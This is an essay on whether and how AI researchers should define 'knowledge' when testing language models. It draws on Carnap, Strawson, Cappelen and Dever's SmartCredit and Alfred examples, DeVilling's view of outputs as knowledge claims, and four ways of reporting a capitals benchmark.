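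Researchers also define their terms whenever they build a test or choose what to train a system on, even if they don't write the definition down. Cappelen and Dever imagine a neural network called SmartCredit, which gives a woman named Lucie a credit score of 550, so low that her bank refuses her a mortgage. The programmers trained SmartCredit on millions of old cases to match the scores human assessors had given, though they could have trained it on which borrowers repaid their loans. By choosing the assessors' scores, they in effect defined "creditworthy" as "what an assessor would call creditworthy". If the assessors had been too harsh on people who often moved house, a network that copied their mistake would do perfectly in training. A researcher who counts right answers about capitals makes a similar decision about what "knows" means, whether or not they tell the reader.

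AI researchers with access to a model can also look inside it, altering its activations to see which answers change, whereas epistemologists mostly test their definitions on invented cases. *Re-Engineering the Concept of Understanding for AI*, a forthcoming paper that Pierre Beckmann co-wrote, argues that this sort of research should inform a revised concept of understanding for AI. It also argues that whoever revises the concept must grasp what it is for, which they can't learn from experiments on activations.

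If the field gave up the word "know", it would still need definitions, because "encodes" and "represents" need defining just as much. But a researcher might reply that definitions can wait. In 2017 Ali Rahimi of Google compared machine learning to alchemy, because programmers built systems that worked but didn't understand why. Yann LeCun of Facebook said the comparison was wrong and that inventions have almost always come before the theory behind them, as the steam engine came before thermodynamics. They were arguing about why the methods work, not about what "know" means, but LeCun's answer applies here to some extent, since nobody needs a definition of knowledge to build a language model.

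Someone who reports that a new model knows 20% more than the old one, however, needs to say how they define knowledge. A boiler at 120 degrees Celsius is 20% hotter than one at 100 degrees if we count from the freezing point of water, but only about 5% hotter if we count from absolute zero. The boilers work whether or not anyone names the scale, but an engineer who wrote "20% hotter" without naming it would tell us very little.

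### Changing the subject

Strawson objected in 1963 that Carnap's method changes the subject. He compared it to giving a physiology textbook to someone who says, with a sigh, that he wishes he understood the human heart. Someone who wonders whether anything in a chatbot could know things may likewise feel that a researcher has changed the subject by offering a formula for how well the chatbot ranks answers.

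Carnap replied that everyday language is like a crude pocketknife, useful for a hundred purposes, but that a special tool works better for some of them. This is a good reply for a developer who wants to know whether her chatbot can safely tell customers where an embassy is, but it doesn't help the person who sighed. Strawson's objection is therefore compatible with using technical definitions, but it gives us a reason to object when an author answers the developer's question and lets everyone else think theirs has been answered too.

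That happens easily, because most people who hear about a result never see the definition. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, the psychologist Lin (2026) cites studies in which human-like cues in an interface changed how users judged a system's accuracy and risks. Lin also notes that the academic publisher SAGE leaves "knowledge" undefined in its rules for authors. The rules warn that some language models have "incorrect or incomplete knowledge of a topic" because their training data stop at a certain year. Lin objects that this depends on the product, since a chatbot may look up newer sources. An editor who relied on SAGE's wording might worry about the model's age when she should be asking how anyone checked the sources it found.

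Developers also have an interest in a generous definition. If BERT-large's developer had counted a fact as known when any one wording worked, instead of requiring every wording to work, it could have more than doubled the model's reported knowledge without changing the model. Critics can likewise choose a definition so strict that a single contradiction means the model knows nothing. This is a good argument for fixing the definition before running the test and letting someone else challenge it, though it doesn't follow that whoever challenges it should also write it.

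Philosophers are well suited to attacking proposed definitions. Their long search for a definition of knowledge since Gettier gives little reason to expect a finished one from them, but it has been excellent practice in finding flaws. Two philosophers, Levinstein and Herrmann, found that the probes for truth failed on negated sentences. AI researchers can find such flaws too, and they came up with the "Banana" test.

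Borrowing a definition from philosophy is difficult. Fierro and colleagues, who work in a computer science department and a center for philosophy in AI, turned to epistemology because they found inconsistencies and gaps in their own field's use of "knowledge". They seem to regard the definition as a joint task, and this improves their tests. Yet even they confused Nozick's account with the one it was meant to replace. Paul's definition has the opposite weakness, because it requires an "instrumental belief" and AI researchers' kind of experiment is needed to find out whether a particular chatbot has one.

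### Alfred tells the philosophers to go away

While writing *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever contacted people who develop machine learning systems. The developers were friendly and helpful, but treated questions about meaning as lunchtime entertainment. Cappelen and Dever turned this attitude into a character called Alfred, who builds AI systems and tells a philosopher that theories of language make no difference to his work, though he would listen to a mathematical idea that lowered his error rates. They call their summary of the attitude a caricature, so Alfred isn't evidence of how many developers hold this view, but his arguments are worth answering.

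The conversation is about whether a system's outputs mean anything, but it also bears on knowledge, because SmartCredit can hardly know that Lucie is likely to default if nothing in it is about Lucie or defaulting. Alfred says that talk of what 550 "means" is loose, and that the bank should take the number seriously only because highly reliable software produced it.

The philosopher then brings up SkinVision, a program that evaluates photographs of moles. Suppose it prints "Malignancy chance = 73%" and a doctor schedules surgery. Alfred says at first that only the doctor has said anything about the mole. When the philosopher remarks on how well the printout happens to match what the doctor means, Alfred decides that the programmer is speaking through the program, as she does when she makes a computer print "Hello World".

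But suppose the programmer had made the same calculation print "Subject is guilty of second degree murder". If the words mean whatever she wants them to mean, SkinVision now makes legal judgments, and makes them very badly. Alfred finds this ridiculous, because the network's training history made it a detector of medical conditions. He is surely right. However, he has just used the training to explain what the output is about, which is the beginning of a theory of meaning, the kind of thing he said he could ignore.

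Alfred has a better argument, which is that his programs are like hammers, useful without meaning anything. When a pedestrian detector beeps, he doesn't care whether the driver learns that there is a pedestrian in the road, as long as the driver swerves. Eventually the detector will be part of a self-driving car, and there will be nobody to inform. The philosopher answers that we could think of people this way too, as obstacles to steer around, but that we gain something by treating them as having beliefs and plans. If we can't do without talk of meaning for AI systems any more than we can for people, it deserves some careful work. Alfred agrees to hear the philosopher's ideas, but Cappelen and Dever say that they have not refuted him.

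They could have challenged his hammer example more strongly. A driver who swerves at every beep will swerve even when a cyclist is beside her. If she takes the beep to mean "pedestrian ahead", she can brake instead. Similarly, a doctor who takes 73% to be the probability that the mole is malignant can weigh it against the risk of surgery for a patient on blood thinners. Responding to outputs without interpreting them works only if the same response is always right, or if the designer has foreseen every exception.

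Calling SmartCredit "highly reliable" also requires saying what it is reliable at. It could match human assessors 95% of the time and still be much worse at predicting who will repay. Alfred can reply that reliability is just a correlation between numbers and later events, with no meaning involved, and that a barometer is useful in the same way. That seems fair, but he must still specify which events he means, and doing so already supplies much of the definition of what SmartCredit could be said to know.

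Cappelen and Dever add that people who say these systems have no content at all also need a theory of content, to explain what the systems lack. Denying that the systems have knowledge likewise requires a theory of knowledge. Lin gives the example of two publishers, SAGE and the Association for Psychological Science, which declare in their policies that AI systems "are unable to replicate human creative and critical thinking". The publishers put this strong claim about minds into a rule for authors without saying which tasks the systems fail at.

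Alfred is right about his own case, though. He reports error rates and makes no claims about what his programs know, so he does not have to define knowledge. If the bank prints a brochure saying that SmartCredit knows who will repay, whoever wrote the brochure should define it. The same duty applies to anyone who makes a claim about what machines know, whatever their profession, including a philosopher who writes that language models know nothing.

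### Judging the answer instead of the system

In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) proposes a way to criticize chatbots without first deciding what they know. We can assess an output as a *knowledge claim*, an assertion presented as justified and reliable, without ascribing any mental state to the system. In one example, a user asked a commercial chatbot for the current time in Tokyo, and it answered 3:47 p.m. When the user pointed out that the chatbot had no real-time access, it apologized and agreed.

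This approach handles the Tokyo case well. The system had no clock, so it had no warrant for its answer and would have had none even if the answer had been right. If its developer connects it to a clock, it may give the same answer with good reason. We can work this out from a list of the system's tools. Searle could agree without giving up any of his views, and so could Cappelen and Dever.

It also reveals a fault that researchers can miss if they measure only a model's confidence. Suppose a model is 70% confident in each of 50 trivia answers and gets 35 of them right. Its confidence is calibrated, but if it words every answer as "The answer is X", users who trust it will be wrong 30% of the time. DeVilling wants developers to train models to qualify such answers, so that they assert each one only as strongly as the evidence supports.

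DeVilling's standard, the "evidential warrant the system possesses", is harder to apply to facts like the capital of Germany, because there is no clock or database to look for. Any warrant the bare model has must be in its weights. To decide how much it has, we would need to test whether the answer stays the same when the question is reworded and whether it depends on the right things. Those tests would bring back the definitions of knowledge that the proposal was supposed to make unnecessary. DeVilling uses the word "know" himself when he says that a model without shipping data "doesn't know" when a package will arrive, though this does his proposal little harm because it is true on almost any definition. He also says that language models lack beliefs, which is a substantive claim of the kind Cappelen and Dever want people to justify.

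Even so, the proposal is useful to people who can't wait for the definition, such as a company choosing a chatbot for its customers. They can ask what a system would need to answer a given question, check whether it has that, and complain if it answers confidently without it.

### Four ways to write up one result

Suppose a laboratory finds that its model names the right capital for 180 of 195 countries in all ten wordings of the question. (These numbers are invented.) The researchers could report this in several ways:

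| Remedy | What they would write | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A qualified word | "The model has knowledge-like recall of 180 capitals" | Journalists drop "-like recall" |
| A definition in the paper | "A model *knows* a capital if it is right in all ten wordings; ours knows 180" | Another laboratory uses five wordings and the same verb |
| A shared standard | "The model scores 180 on the test that other laboratories use" | Developers train their models for the test |
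| Avoidance | "The model was right in all ten wordings for 180 countries" | Readers learn nothing about an eleventh wording |

Avoidance is the safest option for a title or an abstract, and it is close to Lin's recommendation to describe capabilities in functional terms and specify the system's tools and settings. But the laboratory presumably wanted to predict how well the model would handle sentences nobody had tried. Once it says so, it needs to name what it is predicting and state what would count against the prediction.

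A qualified word is useful if the people who use it can explain what the qualification rules out. "Episodic-like", for example, rules out the claim that the jays relive burying the worms. "Knowledge-like" is no substitute for a definition, because someone still has to say which part of ordinary knowledge is missing.

*Evolving Minds, Evolving Language* suggests one way to say this. The manuscript argues that "understanding" and "reasoning", when applied to language models, are metaphors that transfer inferences from people to machines, rather than literal truths or just loose talk. Whether or not "know" is also a metaphor, authors could list which of the usual inferences a reader may draw from it. For example, the laboratory could write that a model which knows a capital, in the laboratory's sense, will probably answer a reworded question correctly but may change its answer if a user insists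 on another city. This would take one paragraph, and Strawson's readers could see from it how far the subject had changed.

A shared standard prevents each developer from picking the definition that makes its own model look best. Car makers measure fuel consumption on a standard test cycle for a similar reason, though most drivers find that their own car uses more. But a single standard for knowledge would probably be a mistake. A test of capitals doesn't help the owner of the SmartVault, who needs to find out about something the system doesn't report. In *On Travelling Concepts*, Stokhof (2025) defends a pluralist view of concepts, inspired by Wittgenstein, as an alternative to both analyzing and engineering them, and applies it to "understanding" in generative AI. If something similar is true of "know", we should expect to need several standards for different purposes, and it shouldn't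 trouble us if they give different results.

For now, a definition in each paper seems the best of these remedies, provided that the researchers fix it before they see the results and keep to plain description in the abstract. The people who make the claim then have to define the word, and philosophers and rival laboratories have something definite to criticize. Papers will use the word in different senses for a while, but readers will be able to see the differences. The definitions that survive may then become a standard. Tom Mitchell's definition of learning spread in roughly this way, because other researchers found it in a textbook and kept using it.
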